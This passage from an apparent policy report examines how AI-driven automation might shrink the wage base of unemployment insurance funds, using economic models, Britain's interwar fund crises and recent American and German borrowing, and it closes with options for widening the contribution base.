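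The step from a smaller base to a higher rate is the weakest. It holds when recipients per contributor rise or when benefits don't fall with pay, and neither follows from a lower labour share alone. The steps also don't have to happen in order. In the third case, the base shrinks although the labour share and the wage bill stay the same. In an ordinary recession, the required rate can double with hardly any change in the labour share.

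Some of the disagreement comes from the word "erode", which can mean that revenue falls or only that it grows more slowly than the economy. Iselin and Nunn's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) projects that rapid AI growth could raise American federal revenue by as much as $216 billion by 2030, although a shift of income towards capital would limit the gain. In the European model, tax receipts also rise, but government deficits grow by nearly 1% of output because people want more health care and education as they get richer, and receipts don't keep pace.

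Bastani and colleagues also find that cash benefits would ease that pressure if they rose in line with wages, since wages grow more slowly than output. In their main scenario, spending on these benefits would fall by 1.5% of output, more than offsetting the rise in the deficit. A payroll fund gets no such relief, because its income also grows only as fast as wages. It needs enough people in insured work for each person drawing benefit, but its income doesn't have to keep up with the whole economy, as a health service's might.

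## Judging how far the base is likely to shrink

To stress-test a fund, a designer has to replace invented figures with estimates of how AI will change total pay and how many people it will put out of work. Economic research is much more helpful for estimating total pay, because most models of automation and public finance assume that people who lose work to a machine find other work or choose to work less. A designer can therefore use these models to test what a fund collects, but not what it pays out.

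### The labour share so far

The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox*, by the economists David Autor and B. N. Kausik. Total pay still grew despite this large fall, because output rose by far more than the 16% needed to offset it. ITIF's calculation for 2026 starts from a labour share of 57%, so the share doesn't seem to have collapsed since 2019.

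By contrast, Autor and Kausik find that the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021 in eleven other rich countries, nearly all of them European. In Britain it has stayed at about 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal forecaster. Across the European Union, employees' pay was 51.9% of value added (output minus the materials and services used up in making it) in 2023. The British and EU levels aren't comparable because only the British figure includes the earnings of the self-employed.

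Computers and the internet spread through all these countries in the same decades, but the labour share fell in some and held steady in others. This makes it hard to predict AI's effect on the labour share from past trends. Most of these figures also end before AI agents could do much office work.

### Inside the European model

Bastani and colleagues find that total pay rises by 2.8% while output grows by 12%, but this result depends on a few assumptions.

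The model divides all work into tasks, and firms spend the same amount on each one. Machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest, so a sector's labour share equals the share of its tasks that people do. In the national accounts, the labour share is 46.1% in the private sector and 77.6% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Public services make up 18.3% of the economy.

If machines take over another 5 of every 100 private tasks and 2.5 of every 100 public ones, the overall labour share falls by 0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5, or about 4.5 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues cite research in which past labour shares fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. At that pace, a 4.5-point fall would take 23 to 45 years. They chose the size of the change as an illustration, not a forecast.

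The workforce in the model is fixed, so total pay moves with the wage. Let *m* be the share of private tasks that machines do, and *p* the cost of doing a task by machine compared with the price of private goods. Competition keeps that price equal to the cost of production, which gives a wage of

*W = (1/p)^(m / (1 − m))*

At the start, *m* is 0.539 and a machine does a task for 20% less than a worker, which makes *p* about 0.902 and *W* 1.128. When *m* rises to 0.589, *W* rises 2.8% to 1.159.

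Since *p* is below 1, *W* goes up whenever *m* does. Total pay therefore can't fall in this version of the model, however many tasks machines take over, as long as people still do some. A designer who used only this version would be assuming that the payroll base won't shrink. If machines saved 30% of a task's cost instead of 20%, wages would rise by 4.4%, and if they saved almost nothing, wages would barely move.

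The government's deficit still rises by 0.87% of value added. Of that, 0.79 points come from the tax base and the rest from the slightly higher relative cost of public services. European governments take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income on average, so each point of income that moves from labour to capital costs them 0.174 points of revenue. The rise in the deficit ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mostly because the gap between the two tax rates is much wider in Slovakia.

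If governments kept services the same instead of expanding them as the economy grew, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points. They could expand services by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want 11.3% more.

None of this pressure affects a payroll fund with wage-linked benefits, because its income and costs both rise by 2.8%. Bastani and colleagues assume that automation doesn't reduce employment. They acknowledge that it plausibly could, and that their results probably understate the pressure for that reason. Their model also has only one kind of worker, so it can't show pay moving above a contribution ceiling.

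### Scarce machines and foreign owners

Two variations on the model matter for a payroll fund, and they affect it very differently from the rest of the government.

In one scenario, foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, as might happen if European firms rented their AI from American companies. The owners take their income abroad, where European governments can't tax it or the spending it pays for. The deficit rises by 2.9% of value added, more than three times as much as in the main scenario. If governments could tax the income where firms use the machines, the deficit would rise by only 0.8% of value added. But wages don't depend on who owns the machines, so total pay still rises by 2.8% and the payroll fund loses nothing.

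In the other variation, the amount of capital stays fixed. AI can do more tasks, but firms can't get more data centres or equipment, so they compete for what exists. The yearly cost of renting capital rises from 15.8% of its value to about 17%. Automating a task then saves only 3% to 4% of its cost instead of 20%, and displaced workers compete for the tasks that people still do. Wages fall by 9% to 10%.

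The deficit rises by 0.47 points in this case, about half as much as in the main scenario, partly because lower wages make public services cheaper. Official deficit forecasts are therefore a poor guide to a payroll fund's finances, since a finance ministry could see less pressure in the same case where the fund loses a tenth of its base.

Bastani and colleagues suggest treating the fixed-capital case as the short run and the unlimited-capital case as the long run, though their model doesn't describe how an economy moves from one to the other. If building enough computing capacity and power supply takes ten years, a fund could be collecting contributions on falling wages for a decade before the gains arrived.

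### Whether a lower labour share can raise wages

Autor and Kausik argue that further automation would probably raise average wages even if the amount of capital per worker stayed the same. They start from the fact that the hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so the wage can rise even as the share falls if output per hour rises enough.

The wage would be zero if the labour share were zero, but if the share were very high, people might be doing work that machines could do better. The wage may therefore be highest at a share in between. According to the theorem, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, that share depends only on the amount of capital per hour worked. A country whose labour share is above that level can raise wages by automating more.

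The theorem doesn't show which side of the peak a country is on, so Autor and Kausik estimated each country's position using data on the United States, Japan and ten European countries. They found that the labour share was above the level that maximises wages in all twelve. In the United States, reducing the labour share by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise wages by 2.4%. They also attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries, where the share rose, they estimate that the rise lowered wages by an amount equal to about 6% of the growth that took place.

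If this is right, a falling labour share would be good news for a payroll fund. But the estimates have a serious problem, which is easiest to see when the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap capital for labour, equals 1. (The American estimate is 0.92.) The percentage change in wages for a 1% rise in the labour share is then

*1 − λ × ln k*

where *λ* is the labour share and *k* is capital per hour worked. Take a labour share of 0.6 and 200 dollars of capital per hour. The formula gives −2.2, so a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.2%. Now measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, which makes *k* 0.2. The formula gives +2.0, so the same fall lowers wages by 2.0%. Nothing about the economy has changed except the unit.

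The 2.4% and 16% figures don't look safe enough to use in a stress test, because the calculation behind them changes the labour share while holding productivity fixed, and what "the same productivity" means depends on the units. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which takes the relation between the labour share and output as given.

The fixed-capital case of Bastani and colleagues also keeps capital per worker unchanged. In that case, the labour share falls by about 9% of its starting value, and wages fall by about the same proportion because output hardly grows. Wages move in different directions in the two models because the models differ in how much more an economy can produce when existing machines take over more of the work.

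Autor and Kausik limit their argument to cases where the labour share falls because of better technology or more capital. If the share falls because a few companies gain the power to charge high prices or hold down pay, they would expect wages to fall too.

### A model in which contributions almost disappear

The bleakest figures for tax revenue come from Casas and Torres (2022), in *Government size and automation*. Their model has a traditional technology that needs people and ordinary capital, and an autonomous technology that uses AI and robots instead. They raise the weight of the autonomous technology in production from zero to 45%, keep tax rates at the OECD average, and work out where the economy settles at each level.

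| | No autonomous technology | At 45% |
|---|---|---|
| All tax receipts | 42% of output | 11% |
| Social security contributions | About 15% | 2% |
| Tax on labour income | About 10% | 1% |
| Tax on consumption | 15% | 5% |
| Tax on capital income | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Consumption tax revenue shrinks because the new machines wear out quickly, at 20% a year, and replacing them takes more of the economy's output.

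A payroll fund can collect more money even when contributions fall from 15% of output to 2%, if output grows enough. Solving the model's equations at 45% gives more than ten times the starting output, so 2% of it is more money than 15% was before. Total pay is also higher, even though people work over 40% fewer hours.

The fund does worst at a middle weight of about 25%, where total pay is about a third lower than at the start. Output is roughly a tenth lower, and pay has dropped from about 60% of output to 43%. These figures compare equilibria and don't forecast a path over time, but a base that shrinks by a third and later recovers is worth testing.

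Like the European model, this one has no unemployment. One household represents everybody, and it chooses to work less because its machines earn so much. Someone who lives on a wage and owns no machines would experience the same drop in work as the loss of a job.

### What earlier automation did to tax revenue

Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, in *Automation and taxation*, looked for these effects in data from nineteen European countries between 1995 and 2016. They tested whether tax revenue moved with the number of industrial robots or the value of computing and communications equipment per hour worked, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year.

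Before 2008, the spread of robots was associated with lower tax revenue and lower income for both workers and owners of capital. The link faded afterwards. Computing equipment was weakly associated with lower total tax revenue throughout the period. Hötte and colleagues conclude that worries about public budgets are short-sighted if they rest only on the early years of a technology, since new jobs seem to have made up for the early losses.

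*Automation and Taxation* (2021), a preprint, reports that before 2008, more computing equipment was associated with lower employment but higher wages and higher total labour income. That combination would reduce contributions to a scheme that charges a flat amount per worker, as Britain's did in 1911, and increase contributions to one that charges a percentage of pay.

The evidence is mildly reassuring but thin. The years after 2008 supply only 171 observations and include a financial crisis, so the effect of robots may only have become harder to detect, rather than faded. Countries also choose when to automate, and according to the preprint, one of its main checks for this, based on other countries' imports of the same technology, had little statistical power. Total tax revenue in these countries was 36.4% of GDP in 1995 and about 37% in 2016, so it at least did not collapse. AI may not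 follow the same course, because robots mostly replaced people in manufacturing, where machines already did much of the work.

### Britain's official scenario

The OBR assumes in its main projection that wages and salaries stay at 40% of GDP for the next half-century. It also models a scenario in which AI cuts their share to 20% between 2030–31 and 2075–76. In that scenario, tax falls from 38% of GDP to just under 35%. The government collects 46% of wages but only 27% of profits, so moving 20 points of GDP from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by 3.8 points of GDP.

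This scenario is meant to be extreme, and the OBR places it at the upper end of published scenarios. The wage share would fall by 0.44 percentage points a year for 45 years, two to four times as fast as the past falls that Bastani and colleagues cite. The scenario also assumes that AI takes over an enormous amount of work without raising GDP above the main projection.

Allowing for growth makes the shortfall in total pay much smaller. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and its highest estimate is 0.8. If the higher figure lasted all 45 years, GDP would end up 43% larger, and total pay would be 28% below the main projection instead of 50%. Even if AI added nothing to growth, GDP growth of 1.6% a year would keep total pay from falling below its 2030 level.

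The OBR attributes the lower wage share to a large loss of jobs, a loss of bargaining power, or both. Its scenario doesn't specify which, though this is the most important detail for an unemployment fund. If everyone kept their job at half the pay they would otherwise have had, a fund with wage-linked benefits would still need only 1.05% of pay. If pay per worker held up and half the jobs disappeared, unemployment would be over 50% and the fund would need about 22%, although the government would lose the same revenue as in the first case.

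### Why economists disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly new work appears for people. Suppose people do 46 of 100 tasks and machines take over 5 of them. If firms spend equally on every task, the economy needs about nine new tasks that only people can do to bring the labour share back to 46%. The OBR cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo finding that new tasks have largely offset displacement in the past. It also cites Lukasz Drozd and Marina Tavares, who suggest that AI could be different because earlier technologies mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised. Bastani and colleagues don't model new tasks separately and treat their 5 points as the net change after new tasks are counted, so their model doesn't help settle the disagreement.

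The best sign would be the labour share within industries that adopted AI early. If it falls and then levels off while those industries are still automating, new work for people is offsetting the work lost to machines. If it kept falling for years, that would suggest machines were taking the new tasks as well.

Another dispute is about how easily firms can get more capital, which decides whether wages rise by 3% or fall by 10% in the European model. The relevant evidence is the cost of computing capacity and real wages. If firms install much more AI at stable or falling prices and wages rise, capital is plentiful. Rising rental prices for computing capacity and falling real wages would suggest it is scarce. American hourly pay rose more slowly than prices in the year to November 2026. This fits scarcity slightly better, but high interest rates and weak hiring could also explain it.

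Economists also disagree about whether AI takes over parts of jobs or whole ones. If AI does the routine half of every claims handler's work, Ines might keep her job and spend more time on difficult claims, provided lower prices bring in enough business. If AI can do all of it, she has to change occupation, and the fund pays her for much longer. Bastani and colleagues assume that some tasks still require people, while Casas and Torres assume that machines can produce goods without them. That difference is a large part of why labour's share falls so much further in Casas and Torres's model.

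The fund's own records can help answer this question sooner than national statistics can. If people from exposed occupations usually find insured work within 26 weeks, at similar pay, the full-employment models are a fair guide. If a growing share of them run out of benefit while claimants from other occupations still find work, those models leave out the main cost. That share is the most useful figure for a designer to track, because claims can raise the required rate much faster than a shrinking base can.

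### Numbers for a stress test

The table applies these results to a fund that starts with 5% unemployment, 40% of the unemployed drawing benefit, and a benefit of half average liable pay. The fund initially needs 1.05% of pay. Changes in pay are relative to what people would otherwise have earned, and liable pay moves in line with total pay.

| Case | Average pay | Unemployment | Rate if benefits follow pay | Rate if benefits stay the same |
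|---|---|---|---|---|
| European model, plentiful capital | Up 2.8% | 5% | 1.05% | 1.02% |
| European model, fixed capital | Down 10% | 5% | 1.05% | 1.17% |
| Fixed capital with higher unemployment | Down 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| British scenario, all through lower pay | Down 50% | 5% | 1.05% | 2.1% |
| British scenario, all through lost jobs | No change | 52.5% | 22% | 22% |

The European model has no unemployment, so the 10% rate in the third case is an added assumption. In the fourth case, an unchanged benefit would equal the average worker's pay, so no government could maintain it for long.

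A 10% fall in total pay seems a reasonable severe case for the next decade, when computing capacity may still be scarce. A fall of a third is worth running as a harsher test, although the model behind it is much more abstract. A fall of half belongs in a projection to the 2070s. None of these sources includes probabilities for these falls or unemployment rates to go with them. A designer has to choose the unemployment rates separately, and should try 10% and 15% with each fall in pay, because the fund needs to stay solvent when unemployment is high.

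## When the fund runs short

Britain's fund was tested within months of its largest expansion. In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme from a few unstable trades to almost 12 million workers, according to EBSCO's *Great Britain Establishes Unemployment Benefits*. The new rates assumed that unemployment would not exceed 6.6%, or about 775,000 people (Luzardo-Luna and Paker, *Economic Relief in Recession*, 2024). Fewer than 500,000 people were out of work when the Act passed. That number doubled in two months and reached 2 million by the end of June 1921.

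When the fund began in 1912, it collected contributions for six months before paying anyone. Many members who joined in 1920 lost their jobs almost immediately, and the rule of one week of benefit for every six contributions would have given them almost no benefit. Parliament paid them anyway. In early 1921, anyone who had worked for four weeks since the previous July could draw eight weeks of benefit. From March, people without contributions could draw 16 weeks if they were "genuinely seeking work". Parliament granted this "uncovenanted" benefit for a few months at a time and kept renewing it.

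Men were drawing 20s a week by then, so 2 million claimants would have cost nearly £2 million a week. The fund had built up a £15 million surplus by the end of the war, which could not last long at that rate. It began borrowing in July 1921. That month Parliament cut men's benefit back to 15s, doubled the waiting period to six days and raised contributions.

The 1911 Act had allowed the fund to owe £3 million. A minister's answer in Hansard (1933), the record of parliamentary debates, shows how far it went beyond that:

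| End of financial year | Debt |
|---|---|
| 1921–22 | £14.0 million |
| 1922–23 | £16.8 million |
| 1925–26 | £7.2 million |
| 1926–27 | £24.7 million |
| 1928–29 | £36.0 million |
| 1929–30 | £39.0 million |
| 1930–31 | £75.4 million |
| 1931–32 | £115.0 million, the legal limit |

The fund paid off more than half its debt between 1923 and 1926, although unemployment averaged over 10% in the 1920s. A contributory scheme can therefore survive years of high unemployment if its rates are set to account for it.

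Most of the jump in 1926–27 came from the General Strike and the long coal stoppage that year. The later increases are more worrying because they came in fairly ordinary years. According to its opponents, the Conservative government had cut the fund's income by £10 million a year. In April 1928 it also loosened the rules on who could claim. People could draw "transitional benefit" with only eight contributions in the past two years, or 30 at any time, and more than 100,000 did. Until November 1931 there was practically no limit on how long someone could stay on benefit.

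### Bondfield's four choices

On 28 March 1930 Margaret Bondfield, Britain's Minister of Labour, asked the Commons to raise the fund's borrowing limit from £40 million to £50 million. Her speech, in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1930), starts from the fund's balancing point, which she measured as the number of people on the unemployment register at which income equals spending.

When Labour took office, the balancing point was 1 million people on the register, but 1.13 million were registered. Labour raised the state's contribution to a third of the total and made the Exchequer, the national treasury, pay for transitional benefit. These changes brought in another £14 million a year. Labour also improved some benefits, so the balancing point rose only to 1.24 million, or about 10% of insured workers. By March 1930, 1.6 million people were on the register.

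Bondfield estimated that another £10 million of borrowing would last until November if registered unemployment stayed at 1.6 million, or until early 1931 if it averaged 1.5 million. Both estimates imply that each unemployed person above the number at which the fund broke even cost it about £1 a week in benefit paid and contributions lost.

She had considered four ways to close the gap. The first was to cut benefits, which she ruled out because Parliament had only just settled them and workers were already suffering from the slump. A cut would also have pushed people onto local poor relief, which lacked the money to support them. She reminded MPs that before insurance existed, she and others had led processions of hungry men through the streets, partly to keep them from rioting.

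She said raising contributions would penalise industry while it was struggling and delay its recovery. The figures support her argument. At £1 a head, 360,000 people above the balancing point cost £360,000 a week. That is about 8d for each of the roughly 10.4 million insured workers still in jobs, more than the combined weekly contribution from all three parties in 1911. She also thought an increase was premature, because she expected unemployment to fall soon.

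The Exchequer had already nearly doubled what it paid, and Bondfield said she could find no reasonable basis for asking it for more. She expected the Chancellor to answer with an emphatic "No".

Borrowing was the only option left. Four months earlier she had called it dishonest to take on a debt with no visible way of repaying it. She told MPs that she still thought so and was in "the grip of circumstances".

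Her argument depended on the slump being short. She had some evidence for this, since the unemployment register had fallen in the first quarter of every year since 1922 and the rise in early 1930 looked exceptional. She counted about 250,000 of the 500,000 people added since Labour took office as abnormal for the season, and blamed a worldwide collapse in commodity prices. An opposition MP replied that he also preferred borrowing in a temporary depression, and thought such a fund could safely owe a year's income. But he questioned why anyone should believe the worst was over when ministers had been badly wrong three months before.

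It wasn't. The debt nearly doubled in the following year.

### The cuts of 1931 and the split of 1934

At the end of September 1931 the fund owed about £104 million and was borrowing another £1 million a week (Hansard, 1939). At £1 a week per claimant, it had about a million more claimants than it could afford. Interest was also becoming a serious cost. Bondfield told MPs that a debt of £90 million would cost £4.3 million a year (Hansard, 1931). At the same rate, £115 million would cost £5.5 million a year, or about 2d a week for every insured worker.

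In July 1931 a government committee proposed large spending cuts, with almost 70% of the savings to come from unemployment insurance. The dispute over cutting benefits helped bring down the Labour government in August. The coalition that replaced it cut benefits by 10%, raised contributions, limited benefit to 26 weeks a year and required claimants to have made 30 contributions in the previous two years. Luzardo-Luna and Paker cite an estimate that these changes excluded 800,000 people from insurance benefit. An Act passed that summer had already tightened the rules for married women, and officials then turned down 82% of their claims.

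People who no longer qualified could apply for transitional payments, but now had to pass a means test run by local authorities. Only about half got the full rate. Standards differed from place to place, even though the national government was paying.

The Exchequer also began paying more in March 1932, when the debt reached its limit and a grant began covering any further deficit. Britain had therefore taken all three of the courses Bondfield rejected, at a time when unemployment was above 20%. Raising contributions in 1928, when the fund was already losing money, would have done less harm because far more people were in work to share the cost.

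The Unemployment Act of 1934 made the division between the two groups permanent. The insurance fund continued to cover people with recent contributions, who were mostly out of work for short periods. In January 1935, a new national Unemployment Assistance Board became responsible for the rest and paid them from taxes, after testing their household income. This is the modern distinction between unemployment insurance and unemployment assistance.

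The fund recovered quickly. By September 1938 it had reduced its debt to £81.5 million and had £44.1 million in hand. It had also raised benefits and shortened waiting periods. Much of this was due to an economic recovery, helped by lower interest rates, house building and rearmament. But the fund had also stopped supporting the people whom the recovery was slowest to reach.

The borrowing had at least paid for considerable protection. Luzardo-Luna and Paker estimate that average expected earnings in 1931 were below a family poverty line in 68% of industries, and would have been in 83% without the scheme. Their calculation takes unemployment as given, so it leaves out any extra time people spent out of work because of the benefit.

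### American borrowing after 2008 and 2020

Each American state has its own trust fund and borrows from the federal government when the fund is empty. If the state still owes money after about two years, the federal government starts to recover the loan by raising the federal unemployment tax on the state's employers, which is normally 0.6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. The surcharge is 0.3 percentage points in the first year, 0.6 in the second, and so on until the state has repaid. Every employer in the state pays it, including those that never dismissed anyone.

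Experience rating pushes up state taxes as well. According to SIEPR, the average rate rose by more than 50% between 2009 and 2012, just as employers were starting to hire again. Surviving firms also had to cover claims from firms that had closed. Bondfield had wanted to avoid this when she refused to raise contributions.

In 2020 about 20 states suspended experience rating to spare employers further increases in their contributions. SIEPR compared five of them with neighbouring states that kept it, and found that layoffs were 30% higher where employers no longer had to pay for them. Five pairs of states are weak evidence, especially in a pandemic that hit some places much harder than others, but the result matches what the theory of experience rating predicts.

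SIEPR also expected the pandemic to add about $270 billion to employers' taxes over the next few years, but the actual increase was far smaller. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* puts state collections at $236 billion for the five fiscal years from 2021, about $63 billion more than if they had stayed at their 2019 level. Even some of that money did not come from employers, because many states used federal pandemic aid to refill their funds or repay loans. General taxpayers covered much of the cost, as they had in Britain.

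Federal loans to the states peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. By the start of 2026 they had fallen to $21.4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*, and California owed nearly all of that balance.

### California's debt in a growing economy

California borrowed about $11 billion after 2008, and employers there paid the federal surcharge until 2018. The state entered the pandemic with only $3 billion in reserve and paid out $24 billion in 2020, according to *Fixing Unemployment Insurance* (2024), a report from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget. The report describes a fund that can't build a reserve even in good years. The state has charged employers rates from its highest schedule since 2004, but on only the first $7,000 of pay.

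Experience rating made this worse in the long recovery after 2008. As claims fell, employers' records improved, and the average rate dropped from 5.4% in 2011 to 4.0% in 2019, a period when the fund should have been saving. California also chose not to count pandemic claims against employers, which kept the average rate near 3% instead of above 5%. This made the recovery easier for employers, but the loan stayed unpaid.

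In December 2024, California's Legislative Analyst's Office projected deficits of about $2 billion a year for the next five years, even without a recession. The federal surcharge raised $775 million in 2024 and was expected to raise $1.6 billion in 2026, according to the California Employment Development Department. Both amounts are less than the projected yearly deficit. The state forecasts a debt of $22 billion at the end of 2026 and $21.4 billion at the end of 2027, according to the taxpayers' group CalTax (2026).

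With the surcharge, California employers paid a federal rate of 1.8% for 2025, or up to $126 per worker (Bloomberg Tax, *California, Virgin Islands Get 2025 FUTA Credit Reduction*, 2025). According to PayrollOrg, the payroll professionals' association, the rate was due to rise for 2026 to at least 2.1% if the state obtained a waiver from an additional charge, and to 5.9%, or $413 per worker, if it did not. The state pays the interest on its federal loan from its general budget, and the California Department of Finance put that interest at $668 million for 2026–27.

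The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends a much higher ceiling on taxable wages and a contribution rate of 1.9%, with 0.5 percentage points going into a reserve. It estimates that a reserve of the size it proposes would have cut the pandemic loan from $20 billion to $9 billion.

### Germany's balancing point

A fund with a high ceiling can also run short without mass unemployment, as Germany's has. Like Bondfield, the German government has chosen to borrow to avoid raising labour costs in a weak economy. Federal loans will cover the employment agency's deficits while the contribution rate stays at 2.6%.

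Her measure also applies to Germany. At about €26,500 per recipient, the agency would have avoided its 2025 deficit of €4.2 billion with roughly 158,000 fewer recipients, or 840,000 in all. It had budgeted for only slightly more than 840,000, so a forecast error equal to less than half a percent of its 33 million contributors accounts for nearly the whole deficit.

### Signs that a fund is heading for trouble

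An overseer should publish the balancing point next to the number of recipients every month. Bondfield's figures show that a break in the seasonal pattern matters more than a single month's number. The register had been above the balancing point before, but in early 1930 it rose in a season when it had always fallen.

A deficit in a good year is the clearest warning, because the economy has already recovered and the fund is still short. Britain had such a deficit in 1928–29, and California has one now.

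A large reserve may cover only a few months of claims in a recession, so reserves should be compared with the cost of past recessions. The standard US measure divides a state's reserve by the average yearly cost of benefits in its three most expensive recent years, both as a share of total wages. A score of 1 means the reserve could pay for a year of benefits at recession levels. Colorado held 0.55% of wages at the start of 2026, and its three most expensive years had cost an average of 1.36%, so it scored 0.40. Only 18 of 53 states and territories scored at least 1, down from 31 just before the pandemic (U.S. Department of Labor).

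Even a score of 1 would give little protection against a lasting loss of jobs. American states expect to collect $44.6 billion in fiscal year 2026 and pay $40.9 billion in regular benefits, with unemployment at 4%. If claims doubled and stayed at that level, the states would be short by about $37 billion a year, and their combined reserves of $75 billion would last two years. Many states would borrow much sooner because they can't use each other's reserves.

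A rise in the share of claimants who use up their benefits could be an earlier sign of trouble. In the U.S. Department of Labor's figures, 1.9 million people used up their regular benefits in fiscal year 2025 and 5.5 million began drawing them, a ratio of 35%. The ratio was also 35% in 2019. So there is no sign yet that American claimants in general find it harder to get back to work than before the pandemic, though a national figure could easily hide serious decline in a few occupations.

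Bondfield had her officials analyse claims by industry, and found that unemployment in cotton had gone from 11.9% to 24.2% in a year. The cotton workers were regular contributors with full rights to benefit, so the fund could not limit what it owed them. A modern overseer needs the same breakdown by occupation, and also by region, because workers in a declining trade often live near each other. In 1931 unemployment was 32.4% in Wales and 12.2% in London.

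Finally, an overseer has to count the spending that governments move out of the fund. By October 1933 the Exchequer had paid £141 million for transitional benefit and its successor, more than the fund's recorded debt of £115 million. Counting only the debt would have missed over half the cost of unemployment support that contributions had not covered.

### Lost demand and new machines

MPs in 1930 argued over whether machines were to blame. Some ministers pointed to "rationalisation", the reorganisation of industries around fewer and more modern plants. The opposition MP who doubted Bondfield's forecast replied that rationalisation would need heavy investment, but investors were moving their money into banks and government bonds.

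Most later research supports him. The First World War had damaged Britain's export industries, and the return to the gold standard at the pre-war exchange rate kept money tight and pushed prices down. The world slump then hit the same industries again. Britain was producing less because it had fewer customers, so the Exchequer ran short of money at the same time as the fund.

AI would be different if it put people out of work by letting firms produce more with fewer workers. National income would be higher, and a government could afford to support displaced workers from general taxes, provided it could tax the gains. The Exchequer's "No" would be much harder to justify, but so would borrowing than in 1930. Leaving the gold standard in September 1931 helped export industries recover, and the fund could repay its debts once people were back at work. Cheaper money won't bring back claims-handling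 jobs if software does the work better, so a loan to pay benefits to Ines and her colleagues only makes sense if other occupations hire them.

Raising contributions could also do more damage than Bondfield feared, because employers with good software can replace the workers who are left.

The two kinds of unemployment partly overlap, though. Interwar unemployment was concentrated in textiles, mining and heavy manufacturing, and stayed high there through the 1920s while other industries did much better. A Lancashire weaver whose customers had gone was in much the same position as Ines. Both had paid contributions and had skills that few nearby employers still wanted. The fund's difficulties in the 1920s, before the world slump, are therefore a better guide to AI-driven job loss than the crisis of 1931.

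The MP's point about investment could help an overseer today decide whether to borrow. If claims rise while companies are spending heavily on new technology and output per worker is growing fast, the jobs are less likely to return. If investment and output are falling too, it looks more like an ordinary slump, and borrowing is reasonable. A recession in the middle of an AI boom would make the two cases harder to tell apart, and firms might well use the recession to automate.

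Nobody can be sure at the time whether high unemployment is temporary, so the law should set in advance how long the scheme will treat it as temporary. It could let the fund borrow for two years once the number of recipients passes the balancing point. If the number were still above that point after two years, general taxation would pay for everyone who had used up their insurance benefit, and the fund would have to set a contribution rate that covered the rest. Two years is a guess, and might be too short for a deep recession. Britain took fourteen years to reach a similar arrangement, and cut benefits during a depression before it did.

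## Widening or replacing the contribution base

If general taxation has to support people whose insurance has run out, the government needs taxes that still raise money when wages fall. Its options range from raising the ceiling on the existing payroll charge to taking a share of every company, and the choice depends on the size of the revenue shortfall.

### A gap of 2.5% of payroll

In the earlier example where unemployment reached 15%, the contribution rate the fund needed rose from 1.05% of pay to about 3.5%. If the rate had stayed at 1.05%, the fund would be short by about 2.5% of pay. American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year, so the shortfall would be about $325 billion, more than seven times what the states expect to collect for unemployment benefits in fiscal year 2026.

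The table shows the tax rate that would raise $325 billion from each source. The figures are rounded and make the generous assumption that nobody changes their behaviour to avoid the tax. No official statistic measures spending on AI services, so the $200 billion figure is a guess. The $60 trillion value of American companies is an assumption from *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025).

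| What the tax applies to | Size | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All wages and salaries | $13 trillion a year | 2.5% |
| The first $7,000 of each worker's pay | $1.1 trillion a year | 29% |
| All personal income | $26 trillion a year | 1.3% |
| Consumer spending | $21 trillion a year | 1.5% |
| Corporate profits | $4 trillion a year | 8% |
| Spending on AI services | $200 billion a year | 163% |
| The value of all companies | $60 trillion | 0.54% a year |

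Spending on AI is still a much smaller tax base than wages. Even if it grew to $1 trillion, a tax on it would have to add about a third to the price to fill this gap.

### A higher ceiling and more workers

*Reforming Unemployment Insurance*, a 2021 plan from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank focused on workers, would keep the payroll charge but raise the federal ceiling on taxable pay from $7,000 a year to Social Security's ceiling, which is $184,500 in 2026.

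Where states have let their ceilings fall behind, they tax only about 20% of wages. If a higher ceiling brought that to 80%, a rate of 0.75% would raise as much as 3% does now. In a state with a $7,000 ceiling, an employer's annual contribution would then fall from $210 to $150 for a cleaner earning $20,000 and rise from $210 to $1,384 for a lawyer earning $200,000.

A low ceiling on taxable wages also makes one well-paid worker cheaper to insure than two low-paid workers. In Vermont in 2021, an employer with a 1% contribution rate paid $141 for one person earning $40,000 and $282 for two people earning $20,000 each. This gives employers an unfortunate incentive to replace several junior workers with one senior worker, which AI may already make possible.

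Raising the ceiling is easy to administer, because employers already report full wages for other taxes. Workers would probably still bear much of the charge through lower pay, but more of it would fall on high earners. A higher ceiling also deals with one way AI can shrink the base. In the ten-person office where AI shifted pay from junior staff to senior ones, a ceiling of 3,000 a week would have kept liable pay at 10,000 throughout. But raising the ceiling doesn't bring in income that is no longer paid as wages.

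The institute would also bring contractors into the contribution base. States would have to use an "ABC" test, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show that she is free of its control, works outside its usual business and has an established trade of her own. Large businesses that rely heavily on contractors would also owe the tax on what they pay them. Companies already report many of these payments to the tax authorities, though some could avoid the tax by buying the same work through small firms. Taxing payments to contractors who can't claim benefits would be hard to justify, but if they can claim, the scheme has to find out why a freelancer has no work.

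Under the same plan, an employer's rate would depend on changes in the total hours its staff worked over three years, with only partial credit for increases. Like other employment-based rates, it would reach companies that automate without dismissing anyone, but only through a shrinking payroll.

### A levy on most incomes

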